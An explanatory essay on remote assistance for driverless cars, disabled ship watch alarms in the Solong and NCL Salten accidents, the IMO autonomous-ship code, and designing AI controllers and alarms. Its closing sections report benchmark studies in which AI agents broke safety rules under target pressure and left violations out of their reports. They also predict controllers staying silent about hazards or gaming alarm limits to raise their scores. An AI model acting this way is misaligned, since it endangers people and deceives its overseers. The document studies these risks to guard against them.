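When requests for remote help differ in urgency, they should be answered in order of urgency rather than arrival. A request from a car on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station should come before one from a car parked at the kerb, even if the parked car's request came ten minutes earlier. Requests after a possible collision should also come first, because moving the car may injure somebody. A request from a car blocking traffic should gain priority the longer it waits, or a steady flow of more urgent requests could delay it indefinitely.

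Helpers can also deal with similar requests together. If 30 cars report dark traffic lights in the same district, one person could confirm the power cut for all of them, much as a cockpit display shows a single "engine shutdown" message in place of the separate alerts that would follow. But that answer should apply only to the question the cars have in common, because it would be wrong at a junction where a police officer is directing traffic.

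Each request also needs a time limit that depends on where the car is. A car that asks for help while approaching a junction at 25 mph travels about 335 metres in the 30 seconds it takes to get an answer. It will often have to stop before the answer arrives, and it should do so before the junction rather than inside it. If it gets no answer within a minute or so, it could turn off the road, take another route or park, if it can do so safely without help. After a possible collision with a person, it should stay still however long the queue for remote help is, and call the emergency services through a separate channel.

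While it waits, the car should keep checking whether it still needs help and withdraw the request if the obstacle clears. It should also check an answer before acting on it, because a gap in traffic that a helper saw 20 seconds ago may have closed. People nearby may be able to help sooner than the operations centre. British proposals for the guidance on the new UN rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would allow manufacturers to handle a police officer's instructions through remote intervention or by letting the officer drive the car.

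The new UN rules also restrict unreasonable disruption of traffic. Under the British guidance, ordinary actions such as waiting to turn do not count, even if other drivers have to slow down. A car that waits 20 minutes at a dark traffic light because its operator has too few remote helpers seems much more likely to count.

### When a request is worth the wait

A company can shorten the queue for remote help by setting its cars to request help less often. Traffic then moves better, passengers arrive sooner, and the company pays fewer helpers. However, the cars also make more decisions alone in uncertain situations, including some that a person would have corrected.

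A request is worth making if the accidents it prevents outweigh the harm from waiting. To use invented figures, suppose a wrong decision at a junction costs $1 million, and a helper's answer reduces the probability of one by 1 in 100,000. The answer is worth $10. If a stopped car costs other road users $2 a minute, asking is worthwhile when the wait is under five minutes. In the queue example, waits exceed five minutes once the surge has lasted two and a half minutes. A stopped car in front of an ambulance could also cost far more than $2 a minute. A fixed rule about when to ask is therefore likely to be wrong either on an ordinary day or in an emergency.

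The calculation also depends on how much more accurate the helper is than the car, and a person who sees a scene through cameras for a few seconds can make mistakes. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, sent a remote helper a question about whether a school bus had its warning signals on. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the helper wrongly answered no, and the car passed the stopped bus. A rule could have kept the car waiting until both its own sensors and the helper indicated that the signals were off. This would cause some needless stops behind school buses, but each would end when the bus moved away.

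## Disabled watch alarms and rules for autonomous ships, 2025 and 2026

A driverless car that needs help can usually stop and wait for somebody to answer, but a cargo ship takes far longer to stop. If the officer on watch falls asleep, the person best placed to help is normally another officer a few decks below, whom the watch alarm is meant to call. The watch alarm was off on two container ships that failed to turn in time in 2025. The Solong hit an anchored tanker off the English coast in March, killing one of the Solong's crew, and the NCL Salten ran aground beside a house in Norway in May.

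The IMO's voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships, which took effect in July 2026, allows a ship's master to work ashore. An alarm in a cabin may then reach nobody. The people who could take over might be in an office hundreds of miles away and might also be busy with another ship.

### The Solong collision

The Solong left Grangemouth in Scotland for Rotterdam on the evening of 9 March 2025 with 14 people on board. According to the *Interim report on the investigation of the collision between the container ship* (2025), which Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) published a few weeks later, the master, Vladimir Motin, took over the watch at 07:00 on 10 March and kept it alone. At 09:47 the Solong, travelling at about 16 knots, hit the side of the Stena Immaculate, an anchored tanker carrying about 220,000 barrels of jet fuel. The impact tore open a cargo tank and the fuel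 caught fire. Mark Pernia, an able seaman who was working near the Solong's bow, died. Everyone else on the two ships escaped.

The table shows how much time Motin had, based on the trial judge's findings in *R v Vladimir Motin* (Baker, 2026) and the prosecution's evidence. The distances assume a steady 16 knots.

| Time before impact | Distance to the tanker | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 47 min | 12.5 nautical miles | Motin probably stops keeping a proper lookout |
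| About 36 min | 9.6 nautical miles | The tanker appears on the Solong's radar |
| 12 min | 3.2 nautical miles | The tanker is visible by eye, according to prosecutors |
| About 4 min | 1 nautical mile | Motin tries to turn, by his own account |
| Just under 2 min | 0.5 nautical miles | Motin could still have ordered an emergency stop |

The 12-minute figure, which depends on the weather, comes from the Crown Prosecution Service's statement *North Sea boat crash captain convicted over ‘exceptionally bad’ negligence leading to* (2026). The MAIB described visibility as patchy, between 0.25 and 2 nautical miles. At 16 knots, a person looking out of the window would have had between 1 and 7.5 minutes of warning. Radar works in fog, so the 36-minute figure hardly depends on which account of the weather is right.

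### What Motin was doing

Motin told the court that he saw the tanker in good time, tried and failed to switch from autopilot to manual steering about a mile away, and then could not avoid it. Baker thought it more likely that Motin did not notice the tanker until impact or just before. For a full minute after the collision, Motin did nothing except pull back the throttle when he heard the engine overloading. He did not mention a steering problem to his crew afterwards. An independent master mariner testified, in effect, that Motin had either ignored a collision he knew was coming or been too distracted to notice.

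Baker estimated that the lapse began at about 10:00 ship's time (09:00 British time). It continued while the chief engineer and the cook visited the bridge for 20 to 30 minutes, and after they left. The jury convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter on 2 February 2026, and three days later Baker sentenced him to six years in prison.

How useful a watch alarm could have been also depends on which account is true. If Motin was telling the truth, he already knew about the tanker, and an alarm that checks whether somebody is on the bridge would have given him no new information. He said as much in court, according to The Maritime Executive's *Solong Captain Denies Falling Asleep Before Hitting Stena Immaculate* (2026). If Baker was right, something that made Motin look up might have been enough to prevent the collision.

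### The man with the key

The Solong's second officer said the watch alarm had been off since at least December 2024, when he joined the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *Prosecutors Assert Stena Immaculate Collision was "Entirely Avoidable"* (2026). Baker said at sentencing that Motin had knowingly broken SOLAS, the ship safety treaty, by routinely sailing with the alarm off. The CPS said he had disabled it "for reasons unknown", so there is no good evidence that he did it to save money or to let anyone sleep. He may simply have found it tiresome to keep pressing the button, but that is a guess.

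A Yorkshire Post report quoted in the mariners' discussion *Manslaughter Trial Begins for Captain of Solong Involved in Fiery Collision* said that Motin, the master, had the only key to the watch alarm system. The IMO intended control to be restricted to the master, which stops a tired junior officer from turning the alarm off. But on a small ship the master also stands watches, and during those hours he can turn off the alarm that is meant to monitor him. The second officer knew that the alarm was off, but the master, who had turned it off, was his superior.

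A better remedy than a second key is to let the master turn the alarm off but have the system report the change to the company ashore every day until someone turns the alarm back on. On the Solong, that would have produced about three months of daily reports before the collision. A second key would not have solved the problem, because the master could have asked for it.

### What a working alarm could have changed

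Baker said it would be speculative to suggest that a working watch alarm would have prevented the collision, and he made no such finding. The alarm's timers help explain his caution.

Suppose first that Motin had fallen asleep at 10:00, just after pressing the button, with the system at its longest setting of 12 minutes. The alarm would have called a backup officer at about 10:12 and other crew at 10:14, nearly 33 minutes before the collision. The call to other crew would have mattered more than usual, because an alarm in the master's cabin is useless when the master himself has stopped responding. Somebody would almost certainly have reached the bridge in time.

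However, Motin was probably awake. He had company for much of that period, denied sleeping, and reacted to the sound of the engine. An awake person can keep pressing the reset button without paying attention to anything else. But at the 12-minute setting, he would have had to press it about three times between the tanker's appearance on radar and the collision, and each flash of the light would have drawn him to a place with a view ahead.

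During the last 12 minutes, he would have had about one such prompt. If it was equally likely to come at any point in that time, there were five chances in six that it would have left him at least two minutes, enough for an emergency stop. But he would still have had to look up and understand what was in front of him. (The Maritime Executive gave the reset interval as 30 minutes, which is far beyond IMO's limit. At that setting he might have had only one prompt after the tanker appeared on radar.)

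A collision alarm is more useful than a watch alarm for an officer who is awake but distracted. A ship's radar can calculate how close another vessel will pass and how soon, and sound an alarm if both figures fall below set limits. The CPS said the Solong's radar alerts were working but did not specify whether any had sounded on the bridge.

The MAIB's 2025 annual report, quoted in Marina Civil's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist*, said that "humans do not make good monitors" and are often reluctant to use alert functions. Nuisance alarms help explain this reluctance. Eight ships besides the tanker lay in the anchorage ahead of the Solong, so an alarm for every vessel within two miles of the Solong's path could have sounded repeatedly for ships that posed no danger. A quarter-mile limit would have removed most of those alarms and should still have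 warned of a tanker dead ahead.

Even an alarm too late to prevent the collision could have saved Pernia. Baker found that sounding the general alarm would surely have saved him, because he was at the bow and did not know what was coming. The ship was only 141 metres long, so he could have got well away from the point of impact in a minute or two. If nobody answers a collision alarm and the ship is still heading for another vessel two minutes later, the system could sound the general alarm automatically. This would occasionally alert the crew unnecessarily, but only when the officer on watch had already failed to answer an alarm, and the crew would probably want to know that.

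### The NCL Salten

The grounding of the NCL Salten is closer to the case IMO had in mind when it wrote the watch alarm standard. On 22 May 2025, the container ship failed to change course in a fjord near Trondheim and ran ashore at a reported 16 knots. The second officer was alone on the bridge and admitted to police that he had fallen asleep, according to The Maritime Executive's *Police Arrest Second Officer Reporting He Was Asleep When Ship Grounded* (2025). Police charged him with negligent navigation.

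He also said that no alarm had sounded. The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025) reports that Norwegian inspectors boarded the ship after tugs pulled it free and found the watch alarm switched off. A spokesperson for the Norwegian Maritime Authority said that the accident might never have happened if the alarm had been on.

A working alarm might have sounded in time, depending on how the master had set the timer and when the officer fell asleep. If he fell asleep just after pressing the button, the ship could have gone more than three nautical miles before the alarm sounded at the longest setting, but less than one at the shortest. Either setting would probably be adequate in the open sea, but in a fjord, where the ship may have to turn every few miles, the longest setting could let it reach the shore before the alarm sounds.

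This suggests that the timer should change with the ship's surroundings, for example from 12 minutes offshore to three near land. The extra presses would annoy officers who already have plenty to do in a fjord, but many of the presses would be unnecessary if using other bridge equipment also reset the timer.

It is also unclear who turned the alarm off, when or why. The authority ordered the ship to repair the system before leaving port, so the alarm may not have worked even if it had been on.

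### Safeguards that disappear together

Both ships were also without a lookout on the bridge. Pernia had been assigned as lookout on the Solong that morning, but Motin said he had judged the visibility good enough to let Pernia help the chief engineer with repairs instead. On the NCL Salten, the seaman on lookout reportedly left the bridge at 04:20, according to *Ship aground in garden near Trondheim, Norway*, another mariners' discussion. Seafaring rules allow an officer to keep watch alone in daylight if conditions are safe, so sending a lookout away can be legal, but it leaves the watch alarm as the only check on the officer.

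The MAIB had found the same combination before. Its *Grounding of general cargo vessel BBC Marmara* (2023) lists the removal of both the lookout and the watch alarm as a safety issue. The ship had run onto a Scottish island at half past three one morning in 2021. Suppose that the lookout is missing on one watch in ten and the alarm is off on one watch in ten (the figures are invented). If the two were unrelated, ships would lack both on one watch in 100, but if the same masters tend to do without both, it could be as many as one in ten. A company that assumes two safeguards are independent may therefore badly underestimate the risk.

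A watch alarm can also be off without anyone deciding to disable it. The prawn trawler Crystal Stream ran aground in a Scottish loch just after midnight on 6 June 2025 and was lost. *Dangers of lone watchkeeping and fatigue highlighted after loss of prawn trawler* (International Institute of Marine Surveying, 2026) reports that investigators found the watch alarm was not connected to the autopilot and was not operating. A crew that expects the alarm to start with the autopilot may never notice that it doesn't, because a properly working watch alarm is silent most of the time.

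These accidents cannot show how many ships sail with the alarm off, because investigators mostly visit ships that have already had an accident. Inspecting randomly chosen ships and reading each alarm system's log would give a much better estimate.

### A crewless survey boat in a wind farm

At 12:13 on 19 September 2025, the uncrewed survey vessel X18 and the Iceni Legend, which carries technicians to wind turbines, collided in the Greater Gabbard wind farm off eastern England. X18 was 4.6 metres long and weighed 840 kilograms, while the Iceni Legend was 22 metres long and had six people on board. X18 sank. The Iceni Legend took on water at the bow but returned to port without help, and nobody was hurt.

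In September 2026, MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision between the crew transfer* (2026) stated that the investigation was complete and that a draft of the full report was in preparation. The interim report gives no cause, and the MAIB has not published any finding that a remote operator missed an alarm. The report lists what investigators considered, including the conditions that day (a clear sky but a low sun), whether the two vessels could see and communicate with each other, and the rules for uncrewed vessels.

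Several different failures could have led to this collision. X18's sensors might not have detected the larger boat, or might have detected it without alerting anyone. An operator might have received an alert too late, or might have responded correctly while the Iceni Legend's crew failed to see a small craft against the sun. Only some of these failures involve alarms, and each calls for a different remedy. X18's wreck is still on the seabed, so evidence about its side of the collision may depend heavily on the data it sent ashore before it sank.

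### The code for autonomous ships

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code, in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), the code covers remotely controlled and autonomous ships, and it defines a ship as autonomous if its technology is designed and verified to control actions without human intervention. The code applies to cargo ships under the first chapter of SOLAS, which generally means ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages, so a boat the size of X18 is far too small to be covered.

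The code is goal-based. It requires an autonomous ship to be as safe as a conventional one, but leaves designers considerable freedom in how to achieve that, much as the new UN rules for driverless cars do. Its requirements include ones for navigation, connectivity and remote operations centres, and it strongly emphasises risk assessment.

Its clearest rule about people is that the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when ashore. During the negotiations, an IMO working group also agreed that the master must have the means to intervene when necessary. Motin had both the responsibility and the means to intervene, but these are not enough on their own, because a master can intervene only after learning that something is wrong.

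Governments can try out the code before it becomes mandatory. IMO planned to re-establish its working group in December 2026 to prepare a trial period, and to start developing a mandatory version in 2028. It expects to adopt that version by 1 July 2030 so that it can enter into force on 1 January 2032.

Until then, ships that follow the code must still comply with SOLAS, including rules written for ships with people on board, such as the watch alarm requirement, which makes little sense on an empty bridge. The country where the ship is registered can accept a different arrangement that is at least as effective, but it has to decide what that means when there is nobody on board to wake.

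The same difficulty arises with machinery alarms. IMO's Code on Alerts and Indicators, which has a new 2025 edition, collects the alerts that IMO's rules require and sets out how they should look and sound. The 2009 edition filled a gap in SOLAS by setting a maximum of five minutes for how long a machinery alarm could go unacknowledged before it called all the engineers. It also described an alarm for an engineer working alone in the engine room, which sounded on the bridge or in the officers' quarters if the engineer did not reset it within 30 minutes at most. Both alarms depend on other people living within earshot.

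### When the watchkeeper is ashore

In a remote operations centre, a colleague at the next desk is already awake and can take over in seconds, whereas IMO's timers allow a ship's backup officer up to three minutes to reach the bridge. Supervisors can also see whether an operator is at the desk, and the centre can keep a record of every alert and settings change that the operator cannot alter.

The colleague who takes over has probably been watching other ships and has only a screen, whereas a master who runs up to the bridge can look out of the window. The audible alert should therefore also identify the ship, the hazard and the number of minutes left to act, and bring up the right radar picture and camera view.

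Copying the watch alarm directly would also work badly for someone who supervises several ships. With six ships and a three-minute timer for each, the operator would have to press a button 120 times an hour, or once every 30 seconds. A single button for all six would reduce this to 20 presses an hour, but it would show only that the operator was at the desk, not that they had checked each ship. Alternatively, the system could record when the operator opens each ship's display and prompt them to check any ship that has gone too long without a check. The allowed interval could be long for a ship alone in the Atlantic and short for one approaching an anchorage.

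Two ships may also need the same person at once. Suppose each of the six needs close attention 5% of the time, independently of the others (again, the figures are invented). The probability that at least two need it at a given moment is then

1 − 0.95⁶ − 6 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.033,

which comes to about 47 minutes a day. Ships in the same area are not independent either, since one fog bank can affect all of them, and requests can then form a queue, as they did for Waymo's taxis. A centre needs a rule for handing over one of the ships before this happens, because an operator who is already dealing with two emergencies is in no position to arrange it.

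### Lost connections and fallback at sea

A fault in the radio or satellite link can prevent every alert from reaching the shore centre, so the ship itself must detect the loss of contact. The centre usually sends a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, and the ship starts a timer when the signal stops.

A heartbeat signal that a computer sends automatically proves only that the link works. If the operator collapses, the signal continues, and the ship carries on as though somebody were supervising it. The ship therefore needs separate checks on the link and the operator. The operator check should send its own signal, which stops if the operator stops responding and no colleague takes over.

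How long the ship can wait depends on how much room it has. If *D* is the distance to the nearest hazard on its course, *S* is the distance it needs to stop or turn clear, and *v* is its speed, the longest it can wait before acting is

*T* = (*D* − *S*) / *v*.

A ship at 16 knots that needs one nautical mile to turn clear can wait about 26 minutes if a hazard is eight miles ahead, but less than four if it is two miles ahead. If the centre allows one minute for the operator to answer, two for a colleague and five for the master to respond by telephone, the full sequence takes eight minutes. There is time for that in the first case but not in the second, where the ship should alert everyone at once and prepare to act alone. Small craft may have even less time. If a boat like X18 first detects another vessel half a mile away and the two are closing at 20 knots, they will meet in 90 seconds,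 too soon for a long chain of calls.

Acting too early also causes problems. Satellite links can drop out briefly, and a ship that stopped every time would lose hours and could obstruct a busy shipping lane. A fixed delay long enough to ignore these dropouts might be too long near the coast. Tying the delay to *T* avoids most of this conflict, because the ship can wait longer where it has more room.

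Slowing down is often the best first step. In the two-mile example, halving the speed to eight knots doubles the time available to seven and a half minutes. The ship loses little if the connection returns, and it uses less fuel per mile, although it may arrive late.

Stopping is a less reliable fallback for a ship than for a car. A stopped ship drifts with the wind and current, and it can anchor only where the water is shallow enough and the seabed will hold, as the captain of the Viking Sky found. Otherwise, it needs working engines to hold its position. Drafts of the MASS Code used the term "fallback state" for a condition prepared in advance, which the ship enters when it can no longer stay within the limits approved for its operation. A ship will probably need more than one fallback state. If it has lost its link but has good engines and sensors, it could continue slowly to a waiting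 area while avoiding other traffic. If it has lost its engines and the wind is blowing it towards a nearby shore, it needs a tug.

Whatever the ship does, other people need to know about it. The crew of the tanker Stena Immaculate had no warning from the Solong, and would have needed at least half an hour to start their ship's engine. A ship that has lost contact with its operator could automatically broadcast this and its intended course by radio, so that nearby crews can keep clear and the coastguard can call the centre. If a few people are on board, for instance to maintain the engines, the ship should also be able to sound its general alarm without waiting for permission from the shore.

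## AI controllers that weigh alerts against fuel and schedule

An engineer can write a fixed rule for when a ship should slow down, balancing safety against fuel and arrival time. Alternatively, a company can train a controller by reinforcement learning. The software tries many actions, usually in simulation, and gets points for the results under a scoring system that people choose. It gradually learns a rule for picking the actions that score highest.

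If an alert lowers an AI controller's score because it interrupts somebody or slows the ship, the controller may score highest by staying silent about a real hazard. None of the studies cited here reports an accident in which an AI system withheld an alert to save fuel or time, so this is a predicted risk. But researchers have built ship and truck controllers that trade safety against cost, and robots that learn when to call for help. They have also tested AI agents that break safety rules to meet targets.

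### One score for fuel, time and collision risk

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous and Sustainable Marine Vessel Navigation*, trained a controller that sets a simulated ship's heading and speed. It does not issue alerts, but its score combines the same competing aims. At each step the controller receives

*r* = 1.5*g* − *f* − *s*,

where *g* is the progress towards the destination in nautical miles, *f* is a fuel cost adjusted for the ship's size, and *s* is the collision risk. Arrival earns 30 more points. A step that takes the ship further from its destination costs one point, and a late ship loses 0.1 points per step for every mile still to go.

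The risk from another ship depends on how close it will pass and how soon. The risk is zero if the ship will stay outside a safe distance of at least half a nautical mile, or if the closest approach is more than 15 minutes away, and it rises to 1 for an immediate collision. The formula averages this risk over the other ships, so the penalty for collision risk in any one step is at most one point, less than the 1.5 points for a mile of progress. If one of ten ships is about to collide and the other nine pose no risk, the penalty is 0.1. The published formula has no separate penalty for a collision.

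Zhang and colleagues compared four learning methods, each using this score, on three voyages through a simulated part of the Indian Ocean with hundreds of other ships. For each voyage, the table shows the controller with the highest score and the one with the lowest accumulated risk.

| Voyage | Controller | Score | Fuel | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (21 hours) | Highest score | 155.5 | 20.5 | 1.47 |
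| | Lowest risk | 154.0 | 18.0 | 0.89 |
| 2 (46 hours) | Highest score | 298.0 | 36.2 | 5.54 |
| | Lowest risk | 287.2 | 21.5 | 3.95 |
| 3 (21 hours) | Highest score | 155.0 | 20.9 | 2.33 |
| | Lowest risk | 145.0 | 28.6 | 2.14 |

The highest-scoring controller was never the safest. On the second voyage, it had 40% higher risk than the safest one and burned 69% more fuel, so its extra points must have come from progress and punctuality. The paper gives a single result for each controller and voyage, so a gap as small as the one on the third voyage could be due to chance.

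A truck controller shows more directly how the choice of costs affects safety. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) prices everything in euros on a simulated three-kilometre stretch of motorway. The driver costs €50 an hour, electricity costs €0.50 per kilowatt-hour, and a completed trip earns €4.41. A collision costs €1,000, representing the owner's share of an insurance claim.

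If the operator gives safety and time equal weight, a collision counts as much as 20 hours of a driver's pay. Driving more cautiously for an extra minute costs about 83 cents in pay and is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of a collision by more than 1 in 1,200. As with the threshold for a single alert, counting the full cost to everyone would justify much more caution.

Pathare and colleagues kept the three objectives separate during training, so an operator can weight them differently without retraining. They also discarded any driving policy that had a collision in testing, but they tested each policy on only five trips. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten would pass that test 59% of the time.

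### How silence can score better

Suppose a ship's controller detects a hazard. If it alerts the officer, it loses 5 points for the interruption and 30 for the delay as the ship slows down, but the alert always prevents an accident. If it stays silent, an accident follows 2% of the time. With an accident penalty of 1,000 points, silence loses 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 points on average, compared with 35 for the alert, so the controller learns to stay silent. Alerting scores better only if the accident penalty exceeds 35 / 0.02 = 1,750 points.

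Over 1,000 such hazards, a controller that stays silent scores 15,000 points better than one that alerts, and causes about 20 accidents. Removing the 5-point penalty for alerts would not help, because the delay alone loses 30 points and the scoring treats an accident as only 33 times as bad as a short delay. A company could therefore create this problem by penalising lateness, even if it never penalised alerts.

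Some researchers penalize alerts directly. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025), an AI agent earns one point for completing a task, earns nothing for failing, and loses a fixed amount, *r*, each time it asks for help. The researchers adjust *r* to keep requests within a budget. For a single decision, asking raises the agent's expected score only if help raises the probability of success by more than *r*. If *r* is 0.1, asking lowers the expected score even when help would raise the chance of success from 90% to 99%. The score also treats all failures alike, so it would be a poor choice for a system whose failures range from a late parcel to a sunk ship.

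*Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robots, uses another indirect penalty. It deducts points for the steps just before a person intervenes, which discourages behaviour that makes people step in. If the same rule trained a controller that could choose whether to alert people, the controller could avoid the penalty either by solving a problem or by hiding it.

A penalty for needless alerts can be useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained an exploring robot to decide when to call its supervisor. The robot earned 6 to 11 points for an alert if the supervisor's help led to progress, and lost one point if the help achieved nothing or the robot made progress without help. Twenty people each supervised a four-legged robot for ten minutes per alert system while also checking images. Compared with fixed rules, the learned policy cut alerts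 from 17.0 to 10.7 per session, and the robot explored 14% more ground. The supervisors also reported a lower workload.

This result is encouraging because the robot did more with fewer interruptions. However, Jiang and colleagues did not report how often it needed help but did not ask for it, and a missed request in their study wasted little more than exploration time. They also measured progress per alert, which automatically improves when alerts become rarer, so on a ship the same measure could make a controller that hides hazards look efficient.

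### Raising the accident penalty

The simplest remedy is to raise the penalty for accidents. At 2,000 points, staying silent in the example carries an expected penalty of 40 points, so the controller alerts. But for another hazard that leads to an accident only 0.5% of the time, the penalty must exceed 7,000 points to trigger an alert. At 1 million points, the controller would alert whenever the probability of an accident exceeded 0.0035%, which could produce so many alerts that the crew stopped responding to them.

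The controller cannot learn from an accident penalty, however large, if no accident happens in training. If training includes only 50 encounters with the 2% hazard and the controller stays silent in all of them, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that no accident happens and its silence is never penalized. Designers can reduce this problem by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur at sea, but only for hazards they have thought of.

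A penalty also does not specify how many misses are acceptable. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are the wrong default for requirements that should not be traded against other goals. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 penalty sizes. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, while the six largest raised it to 75% or more but reduced accuracy. They acknowledge that a size in between might have worked, but testing each new size requires another training run.

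### Limiting the probability of a missed alert

Designers can instead set the acceptable miss rate directly. Let *R* be the total score for fuel, time and everything else, and *H* a critical hazard. Let *M* be a missed alarm, counting an alert that comes too late as a miss. The controller must then find the policy *π* that solves

maximise E[*R*] subject to P(*M* | *H*) ≤ *α*,

where *α* is the largest acceptable miss rate, such as 0.001.

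The usual way to train such a controller, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on automated driving, is the Lagrangian method. It adds a penalty, *λ*, that changes during training. The controller maximises

E[*R*] − *λ*(P(*M* | *H*) − *α*),

and after each round the training software updates the penalty:

*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *η*[P(*M* | *H*) − *α*]).

The step size *η* sets how fast *λ* changes. If the controller misses too many critical alerts, *λ* rises until staying silent no longer improves its score. In the example, silence saves 15 points per hazard, so the controller starts to alert once *λ* exceeds 15, a threshold that nobody has to calculate in advance.

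In Ramirez and colleagues' classifier test, this method reached the 70% target with 15 of 20 step sizes and added about 5% to the training time. In the example, however, when *λ* is close to 15, a small change can switch the controller between always alerting and never alerting, so training may need damping to settle. The method also improves accountability, because anyone who wants to accept more misses has to raise *α* openly, whereas lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning.

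A controller can meet a limit on its average miss rate and still be dangerous in some conditions. If 1% of critical hazards occur in fog and the controller misses a tenth of those but no others, its overall miss rate is 0.1%. Separate limits for fog, darkness and heavy traffic would reveal the problem, though each needs enough test data. The limit also covers only hazards labelled as critical, and a controller may exceed it at sea despite meeting it in training.

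*Exchange Policy Optimization Algorithm for Semi-Infinite Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example of a gap between tested and real conditions. When the researchers enforced a safety limit only at points on a grid, a simulated ship's route broke the limit between those points. Finer grids shrank the unsafe areas but did not eliminate them. The paper's method, which enforced the limit across the whole area, produced a safe route in the simulation.

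### An alarm the controller cannot change

The third remedy is to have a separate alarm, rather than the controller, give the critical alert. The alarm has its own sensor and sounds whenever a reading passes a fixed limit, and the controller cannot access its settings. In the example, the officer would hear the alarm even though the controller would score 15 points higher by staying silent. This works even if the designers have chosen the wrong penalties.

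Pathare and colleagues applied a similar idea to actions instead of alerts. Their truck has a fixed rule that blocks a lane change if the gaps to other vehicles are too small, however high the learned controller's predicted score for the move. When they removed the rule, training produced fewer policies that avoided collisions. But the rule relies on the same observations as the controller, so both could fail if a vehicle is missing from those observations.

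An alarm is independent only if it has its own source of information, which the Royal Majesty's position alarm lacked after the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning. People can also turn a separate system off, as Uber did with Volvo's collision warning before the Tempe crash. They are more likely to do so if it gives needless alarms, so even a separate alarm needs a sensible threshold and a good sensor.

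The controller can also affect whether the alarm sounds through the route it chooses. If the alarm sounds when another ship will pass within half a mile, and slowing down afterwards lowers the controller's score, the controller may learn to pass at 0.51 miles. That distance may be safe in calm water but too close in a strong current. If delays after an alarm are instead exempt from the score, a controller that is running late could gain by triggering the alarm. Designers therefore need to check how the ship behaves near the alarm limit.

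An independent alarm is the best starting point for hazards that could kill people, because it does not depend on the score being right. A constraint is more useful for the many less serious alerts, where some misses are tolerable and a separate sensor for each would be expensive.

### AI agents under pressure to meet targets

Language models can also work as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. A company might give such an agent a delivery target and access to a fleet's schedules or alarm settings. Unlike the ship controller, the agent can read a safety rule in plain language, but it may not follow the rule.

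Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested 12 models in 40 simulated workplaces where an honest approach could miss a performance target. One version of each task in the benchmark, ODCV-Bench, orders the agent to reach the target, and the other only gives it an incentive to do so. A panel of four AI models judged whether the agent had deliberately broken an ethical, legal or safety rule, for example by falsifying data.

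The violation rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 43.8%. Across all models, violations occurred in 7 of 24 runs of a task that set a transport fleet's safety against its efficiency, in 5 of 24 runs of a drone delivery task, and in no runs of a task about testing autonomous vehicles. These numbers are too small to rank the three tasks reliably, but they show that the violation rate depends heavily on the situation.

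Models sometimes broke rules without a direct order to meet the target. In 30 pairs of runs, a model broke a rule only when the target was attractive but not ordered, compared with 50 pairs in which it did so only under orders. When asked later, most models judged most of their own violations to be unethical. The violation rate was lower in newer models in five of nine model families and higher in the other four.

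In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied the pressure to finish a job by giving 12 open models office tasks in 97 scenarios where completing the task meant breaking a rule. The models broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it was in an internal document. The rate rose to 43.6% when they were told to keep going until the work was done and reminded if they stopped. When the user stated the same rule in the task itself, the rates were 4.7% without this pressure and 8.5% with it.

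When agents under pressure to finish violated documented rules, the rule had already appeared on their screen in 98.3% of cases, so ignorance explains very few of these violations. Violation rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Lee and colleagues found that agents often left the violation out of their final reports, so a company cannot rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

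Pressure can come from an agent's circumstances as well as from people. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that longer tasks and unreliable tools also made agents less likely to respect the limits they had been given. A delayed voyage with a faulty data link would combine both conditions.

These tests used artificial situations in which no agent controlled a real vehicle, so they don't measure how often deployed agents cause harm. They still suggest that a rule in a manual is weak protection for an alarm. Repeating the rule in the agent's instructions should help, but denying the agent permission to change critical alarms is safer. In Unfinished-Bench, agents most often broke the rules by using an emergency exception that was available even when its conditions did not apply.

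### Learned alarm filters

Machine learning can also filter alarms after a sensor has raised them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of computer security, describes the common aim of missing as few real threats as possible while suppressing at least a set share of all alerts. This reverses the earlier constraint, because it guarantees a reduction in workload but sets no limit on the miss rate.

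Hospital data show how such a quota can hide real alarms. *SigmaMedStat* (2026) used 498 alarms from intensive-care monitors, of which 340 (68%) were false. A filter that had to suppress 80% of all 498 would hide at least 59 of the 158 real alarms (37%), even if it identified every false one. About 90% of alarms for a fast heartbeat were real, compared with only 23% of those for ventricular flutter, a dangerous rhythm, so one quota for every type would make little sense.

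Limiting the errors directly is better, but whether the limit holds on new data depends on how the filter's setting is chosen. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) tested a filter meant to ensure that no more than 5% of suppressed alarms were real. When the researchers chose the most aggressive setting that had met this limit on past data, it exceeded the limit on new data in two-thirds of runs. If a designer tries many settings, some will look safe by luck. Learn-then-Test, a statistical test that corrects for this, stayed within the limit every time it approved a setting.

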